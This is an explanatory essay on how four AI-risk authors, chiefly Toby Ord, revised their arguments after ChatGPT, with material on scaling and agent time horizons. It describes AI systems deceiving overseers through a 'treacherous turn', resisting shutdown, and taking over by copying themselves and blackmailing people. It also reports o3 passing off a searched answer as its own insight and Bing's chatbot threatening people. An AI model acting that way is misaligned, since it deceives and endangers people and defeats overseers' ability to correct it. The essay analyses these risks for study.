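# How Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Ord revised their views after ChatGPT

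## What the four books claimed and what ChatGPT changed

Between 2014 and 2020, four books popularized the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or take away its control over its future. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in 2020. The company OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It runs on a language model, an AI system that first learns to predict the next piece of human-written text and is then usually trained further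 to make it useful. Language models have since become the leading form of AI, but none of the four authors had built his argument around them.

All four expected the danger to come from a capable agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about a goal, when that goal differs from what people want. This agent-centric risk picture requires the machine to pursue a goal with some persistence, but not to be malicious or conscious. People still dispute whether a system that learned by imitating human writing fits that description.

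### Four arguments about machines with goals

Bostrom's subject is superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and he reasons about it from two theses he worked out before the book. The orthogonality thesis is his answer to the hope that a very clever machine would be wise or kind because it is clever. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and holds that almost any amount of it can in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. Because the definition is narrow, someone who thinks that any fully rational mind would act on moral truths can still accept the thesis, since a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps those truths. The thesis is a claim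 about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be far from easy.

His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. He names five: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no wish to live. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on gathering resources to keep checking that there really are 32, so long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win a trading partner's trust, and one that faces rivals of similar power may find expansion a poor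 investment. Together, though, the two theses imply that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi has reason to take resources without limit and to remove whatever might interfere with it, including people, who are also made of matter it could use.

*Superintelligence* also argues that a weak AI's good behaviour reveals little about its goals, because cooperating may be the best plan even for an AI with a goal its makers would not like. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines researchers who watch an AI in a sealed test environment behave better as it grows more intelligent. They conclude that smarter means safer and let it out. Once it is strong enough to resist correction, it acts on its own goal. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI need not plan this from the start. An AI with the goal of making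 its project's sponsor happy would at first answer questions helpfully and earn money, because those are the only means it has. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. In another variant, the AI lets its makers shut it down, and fails in a way that misleads them into trusting the next system, which will have a similar goal.

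The treacherous turn is hard to test, which both strengthens and weakens the argument. Safe systems would behave well for a long time, but so would systems that were waiting for a chance to turn against people. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to look for evidence beyond good behavior, for instance by examining a system's internal workings or observing it when it has no reason to suspect a test.

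Tegmark's book is less of a single argument than the other three. Kirkus Reviews called it "expert but often wildly speculative". Its title refers to life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. Its best-known chapter sets out a dozen futures, which Conn (2017) summarised for Tegmark's institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In some, people live alongside superintelligence on decent terms, either because everyone respects property rights or because a benevolent machine runs society under strict rules that most people welcome. In one, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology, for good or ill. In another, it decides that people are a threat or a waste of resources and kills them by a method they do not understand. In one future machines gently replace humanity, as children succeed their parents, and in another an all-powerful AI keeps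 a few humans like zoo animals. In others nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state has banned the research, society has returned to pre-technological life, or humanity has killed itself off by other means.

The chapter closes by asking readers which of these futures they want, and the institute invited answers online. Tegmark accepted the agent-centric picture, but he used it to open a discussion about choices. He thought the danger was a competent machine whose goals differ from ours, and he dismissed the tabloids' rampaging robots. His 2017 scenarios already included a ban on superintelligence, but only in unattractive forms. In Conn's summary, the futures in which people deliberately stop short of superintelligence involve either an Orwellian state or an Amish-style retreat from technology.

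In *Human Compatible*, Russell criticises the foundation of his own field, the practice of building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people, which he calls the "standard model". He argues that such machines might work too well, because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a machine more intelligent than they are will achieve what they wrote down. His example is the algorithm that selects items for a social media feed. Its objective is clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to make users more predictable, which he thinks means making them more extreme. This mechanism is plausible, but it is much harder to show that an algorithm caused the political consequences he attributes to it, which include a resurgence of fascism.

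Russell's most famous illustration is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Nobody has told it to value its own existence, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent robot has a reason to disable the switch. Bostrom had made the same point about staying in existence.

Russell's remedy is to remove the fixed objective. A Quanta Magazine profile of his work lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He and his colleagues proved, in a simple mathematical model called the off-switch game, that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

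Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so if those were the only options he would book. He can also ask her first, and let her switch him off if she objects. Suppose every value in the range is equally likely and Harriet says yes only when the booking would be good for her. Then she says yes six times in ten, the booking is worth 30 on average in those cases, and asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking beats booking because her veto removes all the losses. If *u* stands for the unknown value to Harriet and E for an average over Robbie's uncertainty, the general result is

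E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to her, and the right side is the value of the better choice that Robbie can make alone. The two are equal when Robbie has no uncertainty about what she would decide, which is always the case for a machine with a fixed objective.

The proof assumes that Harriet knows her own interests and acts on them. If she sometimes refuses good bookings or accepts bad ones, asking is worth less than 18, and with enough mistakes it is worth less than 10. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that a machine which assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that somebody who lost at chess by playing a bad move had wanted to lose. Preferences also change over a lifetime, and it might be easier for a machine to shape them than to satisfy them. A sound design would not stop somebody from building an unsound one, and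 Russell was pessimistic about enforcement, citing the world's poor record against malicious software.

Ord's book is about existential risk in general, which means a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI takes up only part of one chapter, though he estimates that it is the largest single risk. The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces those thirteen pages. Ord argues that humanity controls its own destiny because of its mental abilities, and that if it builds something with greater abilities, it should expect to lose that control unless it has a very good plan for keeping it. That plan would be alignment, which means making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what people want. He thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. An agent trained by reward needs a reward function, which specifies which acts and states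 earn reward, but human values are too subtle to write down as a reward function and too tangled to infer reliably from behaviour. A highly intelligent agent with a flawed reward function would resist shutdown and any change to its rewards, seek resources, and hide all this until people could no longer stop it.

He also sketched how an AI system might take over without robots. It copies itself to thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money, and then pays, persuades or blackmails people into acting for it. Human criminals have already done all of these things. Only the final step from criminal power to world power is speculative, as Ord acknowledges.

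Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. In an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total for all risks together was 1 in 6. These are personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", and he says elsewhere that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI.

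Ord limited his claim about deception and takeover to "the existing paradigm", by which he meant deep learning combined with training by reward, and said he hoped for a different paradigm in which the problems would not arise. He also reported that people on both sides of the argument expected human-level AI in decades, not years, and that those who urged caution typically wanted alignment research rather than regulation.

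### From AlphaZero to ChatGPT

The systems that impressed these authors played games. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, and Russell opens his book with it as a landmark. AlphaGo started by studying human games, but its successor AlphaZero was given only the rules. It played against itself, starting with random moves, and learned from wins, draws and losses. This technique is called reinforcement learning, and it uses rewards to make behaviour that scores well more likely. AlphaZero went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and far surpassed every human at Go within eight. Ord called the ability to learn games "perhaps the most important sign of things to come". Bostrom published before these systems appeared. His theses concern agents in general rather than a particular technique, which makes them harder to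 confirm and harder for a change of technique to refute.

OpenAI made ChatGPT differently. In the first and longest stage, a neural network learned to guess what comes next in an enormous body of text, largely from the internet, with no winning or losing involved. After "The capital of France is", the network gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The value of −log *p* is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Nobody supplies grammar or facts, but the network picks up a good deal of both because they improve its guesses. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT*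 (2022), an essay from the week after the launch, dates the breakthrough to the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI adopted for its GPT models.

This is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce the behaviour of others, here the choices people make when they write. A network at this stage only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, because questions often come in lists.

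The next stage trains the predictor to converse. OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model, and then trained the network further on these conversations. The network is still learning to imitate, but it now imitates a single character, the helpful assistant, rather than people across the internet.

In the last stage of ChatGPT's training, people ranked alternative answers to the same question, as Bouchard (2022) describes in *What is ChatGPT?*. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Reinforcement learning, the method that made AlphaZero, then shifted the chatbot towards answers that score well. The score is a learned estimate of human approval, which is an imperfect guide, and Bouchard judged that the fluent replies could still be illogical or wrong. Companies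 have since added much more reinforcement learning to this 2022 recipe.

The books had treated human values as something developers would struggle to get into a machine. AlphaZero had an objective from the start of training, and nothing in its play was human except the rules of the game. Language models, by contrast, pick up a great deal about how people behave and what they value before anyone tries to teach them values. Their only objective at that stage is to predict text accurately, not to bring about a particular state of the world.

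How much this helps depends on whether a system that knows what people want will act on it. Ord had already assumed that a misaligned system would understand what its makers intended, and he worried that this understanding would not change its goals. Bostrom, however, had conceded in 2012 that a machine made directly from a human template might inherit human motives, though he was thinking of a detailed copy of a brain rather than a model trained on what people type.

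Of the four authors, Russell has the best-documented opinion of language models just before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2022 he wrote that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, showed "intriguing abilities" to answer questions, but that such systems' understanding of language was "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought it too optimistic to suppose that more data and computing power would produce general-purpose AI. He expected the field to move back over the coming decade from relying on large neural networks alone towards systems built on logic and probability theory, though he granted that few colleagues would agree. Nearly half of that decade has passed without such a shift, and large language models lead the field. Russell's case against fixed objectives does not depend on this forecast, which was about method.

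### Kept, amended or dropped

An author who stops discussing a claim may still believe it, so comparing views before and after ChatGPT requires a rule. A claim is kept if its author has restated it since November 2022. It is amended if he has restated it with a changed content or condition, such as a different number or a remedy that now depends on a law. It is dropped only if he disowns it or leaves it out of a place where it would belong. If Bostrom writes about the dangers of building superintelligence and never mentions the treacherous turn, that is some evidence that he has dropped it, though weaker than a retraction. The same omission in a work about leisure would not be evidence. Ord's margin of error is a factor of three, so a move from 10 per cent to 8 would not show much change in his view.

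The authors may also have changed their views after ChatGPT for other reasons. They have had years of criticism, new colleagues, and governments that suddenly wanted their advice. The best evidence of a cause is an author's own statement that language models changed his opinion. The next best is a dated statement from shortly before the launch, such as Russell's 2022 essay, because it narrows the period in which the change can have happened.

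*Human Compatible* was reissued in the UK after ChatGPT's release. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) gives the date as 28 September 2023 and mentions an afterword, which runs to about 26 pages and covers developments since 2019. The opening chapter still contains Russell's 2019 judgement that success in AI is "quite unlikely" to come "in the next few years". That reprinted sentence does not count as a restatement of his view, but the afterword does, because he wrote it after ChatGPT's release. For Bostrom, Tegmark and Ord, the evidence is what they have written, said and campaigned for since then.

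## Toby Ord's 2024 review of The Precipice

Of the four, Ord revised the views in his book most explicitly, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave at an effective altruism conference on 4 February 2024. He had finished writing the book about five years earlier, and he reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had changed since then. He picked out three developments in AI: language models had replaced game-playing agents at the forefront of the field, the world's largest companies had joined the race to build advanced AI, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

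### A threat that no longer directly applied

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading work on general-purpose AI consisted of agents that learned games by reinforcement learning. These agents act in a virtual world and keep trying to win however hard an opponent resists. The book's scenario, which Ord credits to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, is roughly the same but with humanity as the opponent. Language models, by contrast, answer a question and stop. Ord said they "are not (inherently) agents", so the scenario "doesn't directly apply", and he called this a big deal.

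Ord expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, but he thought they would have a choice, and he saw two ways to use it. A lab could first build general AI that was not an agent, align it, and use it to help with safety measures for agents. Or governments could outlaw advanced agents, and people would still benefit from other kinds of advanced systems. Both ideas depend on restraint, since a system that books a flight is worth more to most customers than one that explains how to book it. In June 2025, however, Ord told 80,000 Hours that his talk had come at the "high water mark" of the changes it described. Developers had since turned back to agents and reinforcement learning, and he thought this might mean a return to the dangerous kind of system.

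Language models also learn a great deal about human values from their training text. Ord put that text at something like a trillion words, including Wikipedia, textbooks and novels, and remarked that almost all fiction is about people doing things to other people and judgements of what they did. He credited Russell with predicting this. The game-playing systems had no such information, and nobody had a clear idea of how to teach it to them. Ord told 80,000 Hours that even in a game where one cluster of pixels shoots another, the system may have no more notion of killing than a chess program has when it takes a knight. In the talk, he said that the problem with language models was no longer supplying information about ethics but "making them care".

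*The Precipice* already discussed both the difficulty of getting human values into a machine and the risk that a machine might understand those values but pursue something else. In the talk, Ord drops most of his worry about the first problem but keeps his worry about the second. This concession is smaller than it sounds, because the book's takeover scenario relied on the second kind of machine. A system needs to understand people well to hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it.

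Ord still thought in 2025 that nobody knew whether a model's moral knowledge guided its behaviour. One example he gave 80,000 Hours came from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which showed o3 solving a picture puzzle with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and a question mark, and a warning that the answer was not 6. The picture is a gear stick and the answer is R, for reverse. When Ord read the published reasoning, he found that the model had searched the web for the puzzle, reached a newspaper page that explained it, and then written as though the idea of cars had just occurred to it. A model that has read so much fiction could surely explain what is wrong with passing off a looked-up answer as an insight. A single transcript can't show why it did so anyway, but Ord connected such cases with reinforcement learning, which rewards results and so encourages solutions that nobody intended. A year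 later, he complained that models write persuasive essays for their user when they ought to point out the weaknesses in their own arguments (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

Ord could catch o3 because it reasoned in English. By 2026 he counted this readable reasoning as another great advantage of language models, one he had not mentioned in the talk. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he said that ten or twenty years earlier people would have thought it insane to expect that researchers could read what an AI was thinking. Nobody had planned this as a safety measure. He feared that a company might give it up to save a modest amount of computing power, and said that whoever made such reasoning unreadable in return for a substantial gain in ability might have done the worst piece of research in history.

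### The human-level plateau

Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would accelerate through the range of human ability, because he saw nothing special about that range. AlphaZero had done this at chess and Go. Ord argued that the human range is special for language models because it is the level of the text they learn from. Training on human writing raises their abilities very quickly towards the human level, but may then stop raising them. A model could still know more subjects than any person and write faster, but "without some new approach", he said, it might not exceed the best humans in each area. If developers then turned to other kinds of training to get further, progress might fall back to a slower pace.

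The scoring rule that language models learn from, under which a model pays a penalty of −log *p* when it gave probability *p* to what a person actually wrote, shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model learns from records of amateur chess games, and that in one position 70 per cent of players make a tempting mistake while 30 per cent find the winning move. A model that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 pays about 0.61 on average. A model that gives the winning move 0.9 and the mistake 0.1 pays about 1.64, although it would play much better chess. In general, if *q*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, the average penalty

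−Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

is lowest when every *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ. Training of this kind rewards a model for making human mistakes as often as humans do.

The limit is less firm than the chess example suggests. A model also has to predict grandmasters' moves, so if it can tell from the earlier moves that a grandmaster is playing, it should play like one. This is why Ord put the limit at the level of the best humans, not the average. Some texts also record results that took years to find, and predicting the last page from the first would take more ability than the writers had when they started. So prediction rewards some superhuman ability in principle, and Ord said only that models "may" plateau.

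In late 2024 companies began using a new approach to training. They gave models hard mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, let them write out long attempts, and adjusted the networks to make successful attempts more likely. This training rewards a model for being right, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models' scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI researchers use as a test, had risen from a couple of per cent to nearly full marks by the end of 2025.

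In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, and the model found a slightly better one. Ord was impressed because mathematicians had spent real effort on this problem, unlike most that AI had solved before. But he called the result a little shallow. The model had connected the problem to a distant area of mathematics, and a person who happened to know both areas might have done the same. If so, the disproof fits his 2024 argument, which allowed that a model could cover more subjects at once than anyone alive.

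Ord told 80,000 Hours that few people had tried to refute the conjecture because nearly everyone believed it. The disproof is still evidence against a firm ceiling on AI ability at human level, because the model found a better arrangement that the mathematicians who did work on the problem had not found.

Ord's argument has not been refuted, because he said what would happen without a new approach, and there was one. His remaining claim is about imitation alone, and it is now difficult to test because the leading models no longer rely only on imitation. His best evidence in 2025 was GPT-4.5, which used ten times the computing power of its predecessor GPT-4 and reportedly disappointed OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw a kink in the curve at GPT-4.5, but granted that others disagreed. A shortage of good text to learn from would explain the disappointment just as well as a ceiling at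 human level.

His suggestion that progress beyond human level might be slower has held up less well. He repeated it in 2025, when he thought a return to reinforcement learning might bring slower gains, confined to narrow areas. He also thought models might instead learn from their own long reasoning, reason better as a result, and repeat the process until their abilities exploded. In mathematics, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture came less than two years after the first models trained with the new reinforcement learning, so progress there has hardly slowed.

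The prediction of narrowness is still in dispute, and the plateau argument now depends on it. Most skills don't produce answers that a computer can check. Ord told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that an AI learning to run a café the way these models learned mathematics would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He said there wasn't much of a theory of how AI would become superhuman at such things. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested two ways it might happen. Great skill at tidy problems could carry over to messy ones, or companies could pay people to grade the messy work, which by some estimates would only double the cost of that part of training. Ord agreed with both. In a piece recorded the next day, Wiblin (2026) called the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. He said the best attempts to measure it were odd experiments,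 such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

Ord thought that even mathematics contained work of the messy kind. He asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine a machine that could prove or disprove any statement in a microsecond. If it worked through every possible statement in turn, the stars would burn out before it reached the Erdős conjecture, so somebody would still have to choose the questions. He ranked inventing whole new fields, such as Claude Shannon's information theory, above choosing questions, and said that AI had not shown it could do this at all. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture does not contradict him, because Erdős himself posed the question. Ord allowed that the other abilities might follow within a year or so. He also observed that people had thought chess, then Go, then fluent English was the last ability AI needed, and had found another each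 time, though AI did go on to acquire all three.

### Racing and governance

The technology that brought human values into AI systems also made them enormously expensive, and Ord blamed the expense for much of what went wrong next. Labs that had once been academic and cautious came to depend on corporate partners for computing power, and the partners wanted products quickly. In 2023 Microsoft used its stake in OpenAI to challenge Google in web search. Its Bing chatbot threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher and to take revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord did not think the chatbot wanted revenge. He said it "still wasn't really an agent" and was simulating a persona who acts like that, but its messages would have been threats if a person had written them. The case complicates his relief about agents, because it suggests that a system could do harm by playing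 a character with a goal, whether or not it has one of its own.

Google responded by merging its two AI labs and rushing language models into its products. Ord thought this racing was simply bad. He worried that the big companies understood the risks less well than the labs did. He also worried that they would force riskier releases, fight helpful regulation and make it harder for a lab to stop if its own system looked too dangerous. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had since seen evidence that the competitors would cut corners to win.

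Ord thought governance had improved. In the sixteen months before the talk, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, had warned publicly about extinction. At a British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had each founded a safety institute. In The Precipice (2020), Ord had reported that those who urged caution mostly wanted research rather than regulation. In the talk, he described the need to regulate the most advanced AI as a respected standard position among many leaders in AI and politics.

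His satisfaction lasted little more than a year. By June 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, the conversation that began at Bletchley had "petered out a bit", and neither the companies nor American regulators wanted much regulation. He was surprised that the governor of California had vetoed a safety bill that the state's legislature had passed by wide margins. In July 2026 he compared the situation with the Second World War. He used a 1 per cent chance of extinction as an illustration, not a new estimate, and noted that it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the war caused. He thought the effort going into prevention was not remotely on that scale.

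Ord signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and later signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers the term "moratorium" to "pause" because a moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it, while a pause ends by default. His precedents are the moratoriums on human cloning and heritable genetic engineering, which scientists adopted when the techniques were close to working. In 2025 he gave something similar for AI beyond human level a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success, and thought it foolish to give up that chance without trying.

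Ord sounded more hopeful in 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China would come to see an agreement as in their own interest as the danger became visible in existing systems and no longer had to be extrapolated. To get around the problem of trust, he suggested that each country could bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's, and destroy them together. That would work only if progress is gradual enough for people to see the danger coming, and he admitted that he did not know where to draw the line for a moratorium. In the 2024 talk he had suggested drawing it between agents and other systems. Since then he has mostly discussed limits on how capable AI may become, how fast it may improve, or how much computing power companies may use to automate their own research.

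### The estimate of 1 in 10

At the end of the talk, Ord declined to give new risk estimates. He said the book's figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". He did say that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the many changes affecting pandemic and AI risk added up to no clear direction. When 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI had drifted up or down, he replied, "I'm not sure." He thought the technology had turned out well, more through luck than steering, and called its grounding in human values and its lack of built-in agency "real gifts", but he weighed these against the race to develop it.

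An estimate can stay the same while the scenario behind it changes, if other changes offset the difference. For example, with invented numbers, if a goal-seeking agent accounted for nine of the original ten percentage points and language models halved that, the race or some new danger would have to add four and a half points to restore the total. Ord has not said how much weight he gives each change, so nobody can check whether his adjustments balance.

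The question is less pressing because Ord's estimate is rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Any risk between about 3 and 32 per cent rounds to 1 in 10, so halving a 10 per cent risk would not change the estimate. This is a fair defence of the number, but it also means that the developments he described in the talk could not have changed it unless they had changed the risk about threefold. Perhaps the estimate never depended much on the details of reinforcement learning. The book's broader argument, that people should expect to lose control to anything with greater mental abilities than theirs, applies to language models too.

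The estimate also covers a whole century, so it depends little on when in that century powerful AI arrives. In July 2026 Ord told 80,000 Hours that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world if it wanted to was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from about three to a hundred years away. An earlier date within the century would change the total only if people were less prepared, as Ord thinks they would be.

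## Toby Ord on inference scaling and its effect on AI governance

Since January 2025, Ord has written a series of essays about what it costs to make AI systems more capable, from *The Scaling Paradox* to *Broad Timelines*, which he posted on his own site in March 2026. He asks how much computing power each improvement takes, who pays for it and what follows for governments. He scarcely discusses the systems' goals, whereas in *The Precipice* he asked what a highly intelligent agent would do to reach its goal and whether people could stop it.

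Developers used to devote most of their computing power to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024 they have also used a lot of it for reinforcement learning afterwards. They can also use more each time the finished model answers a question, usually by letting it write out thousands of words of reasoning first. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference scaling means using more computing power at this stage to get better results.

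### Diminishing returns to computing power

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord looked again at the scaling laws that had persuaded companies to build ever larger models. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers had measured a model's loss, its average penalty of −log *p* for each piece of text it had to predict, in training runs of many sizes. The loss fell in proportion to a small negative power of the computing power *C*:

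loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply *C* by 2²⁰, or about a million, because (2²⁰)^0.05 = 2. Halving the loss by adding training text takes about 2,000 times as much text (2¹¹), and halving it by enlarging the network takes about 8,000 times as many adjustable numbers (2¹³).

Halving the loss is a bigger improvement than it sounds, though. On the graph Ord used, the loss fell from 6 to 3, which means the probability the model typically gave to the right continuation rose from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Ord also acknowledges that progress has been fast. He cited estimates that each year developers had quadrupled their training compute, while better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase a year, enough to reach a factor of a million in about five and a half years, instead of the ten it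 would take through added compute alone. But this works only while companies can keep multiplying their spending. Ord thinks they were willing to do so because the prize, which might be more than half of all human labour, could justify enormous spending.

The same diminishing returns are hard to see in the graphs OpenAI used to announce o1, its first reasoning model (a model that writes out long chains of working before it answers). The graphs show o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising in a straight line, but each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing power, so each further gain requires a multiple of the computing power used for the one before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes for inference and reinforcement learning. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20 per cent to 80, while a hundred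 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 per cent to 66. The second slope is half as steep, so climbing from 20 to 80 through reinforcement learning would need twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the training.

Companies got these gains cheaply because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. He estimated that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, enough to use five years of the world's electricity.

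That figure depends on several rough estimates, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges an important one. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pointed out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and that Ord had estimated slopes from a handful of points. Training methods also differ, and in one published comparison a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the same were true of the leading models, the 10,000 would fall to 100 and reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference does.

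Ord has a reason to expect poor scaling whatever the exact slope. A model in pre-training learns something from every fragment of text, but when it works on a problem with a pass-or-fail answer, it may write many thousands of fragments before it learns whether it succeeded. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Tremlett and Ord give Ord's estimate that switching from pre-training to such problems cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million. However, learning whether a proof works may be more useful than learning the next word of a website comment.

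His evidence is better on where the first reasoning models' gains came from. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was developed from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, but by only 6 when he held the length of the reasoning fixed. The other 28 came from letting the model write up to 30 times as much. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on a test of graduate-level science and 92 per cent on a mock AIME. So training had mostly taught the model to make use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every question.

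### How long an agent can work before it fails

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used these tasks to estimate each agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts. The time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish faster.

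Ord wondered why an agent that could do a day's work could not simply do it twice and so complete a two-day task. In an essay of May 2025 he proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, like decaying atoms. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 1 in 4 chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T*₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

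*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

and the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate *p* is *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*). Suppose *T*₅₀ is 10 hours. The agent then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 10 × 0.322 hours, or about 3.2 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 10 × 0.0145 hours, or about 9 minutes.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers where his has one. He made no formal statistical comparison. The fit was only fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which under Ord's formula implies an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, but METR estimated 15. Across all the models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was about five times shorter than the 50 per cent one, while Ord's formula implies about three times. The curve fitted human results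 even less well. People succeeded half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 0.4 per cent on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

Hamilton (2026) then tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate may change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

When *k* is 1 this is Ord's formula, and when *k* is below 1 an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Less than two weeks later Ord announced that his hypothesis was probably wrong. Taking his own summary figure of 0.6 for the AI agents, the correction makes a large difference even if the 50 per cent horizon stays at 10 hours:

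| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The 0.4-second figure is not credible, because competent people do not fail one in a hundred tasks that take half a second. The curve describes human performance well on tasks that take hours but not on very short ones, and the same may be true for AI. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Ord notes that their estimates of the 99 per cent horizon differ by a factor of 20, and reasonably concludes that nobody knows what it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 per cent figure, partly because a few faulty tasks could distort it.

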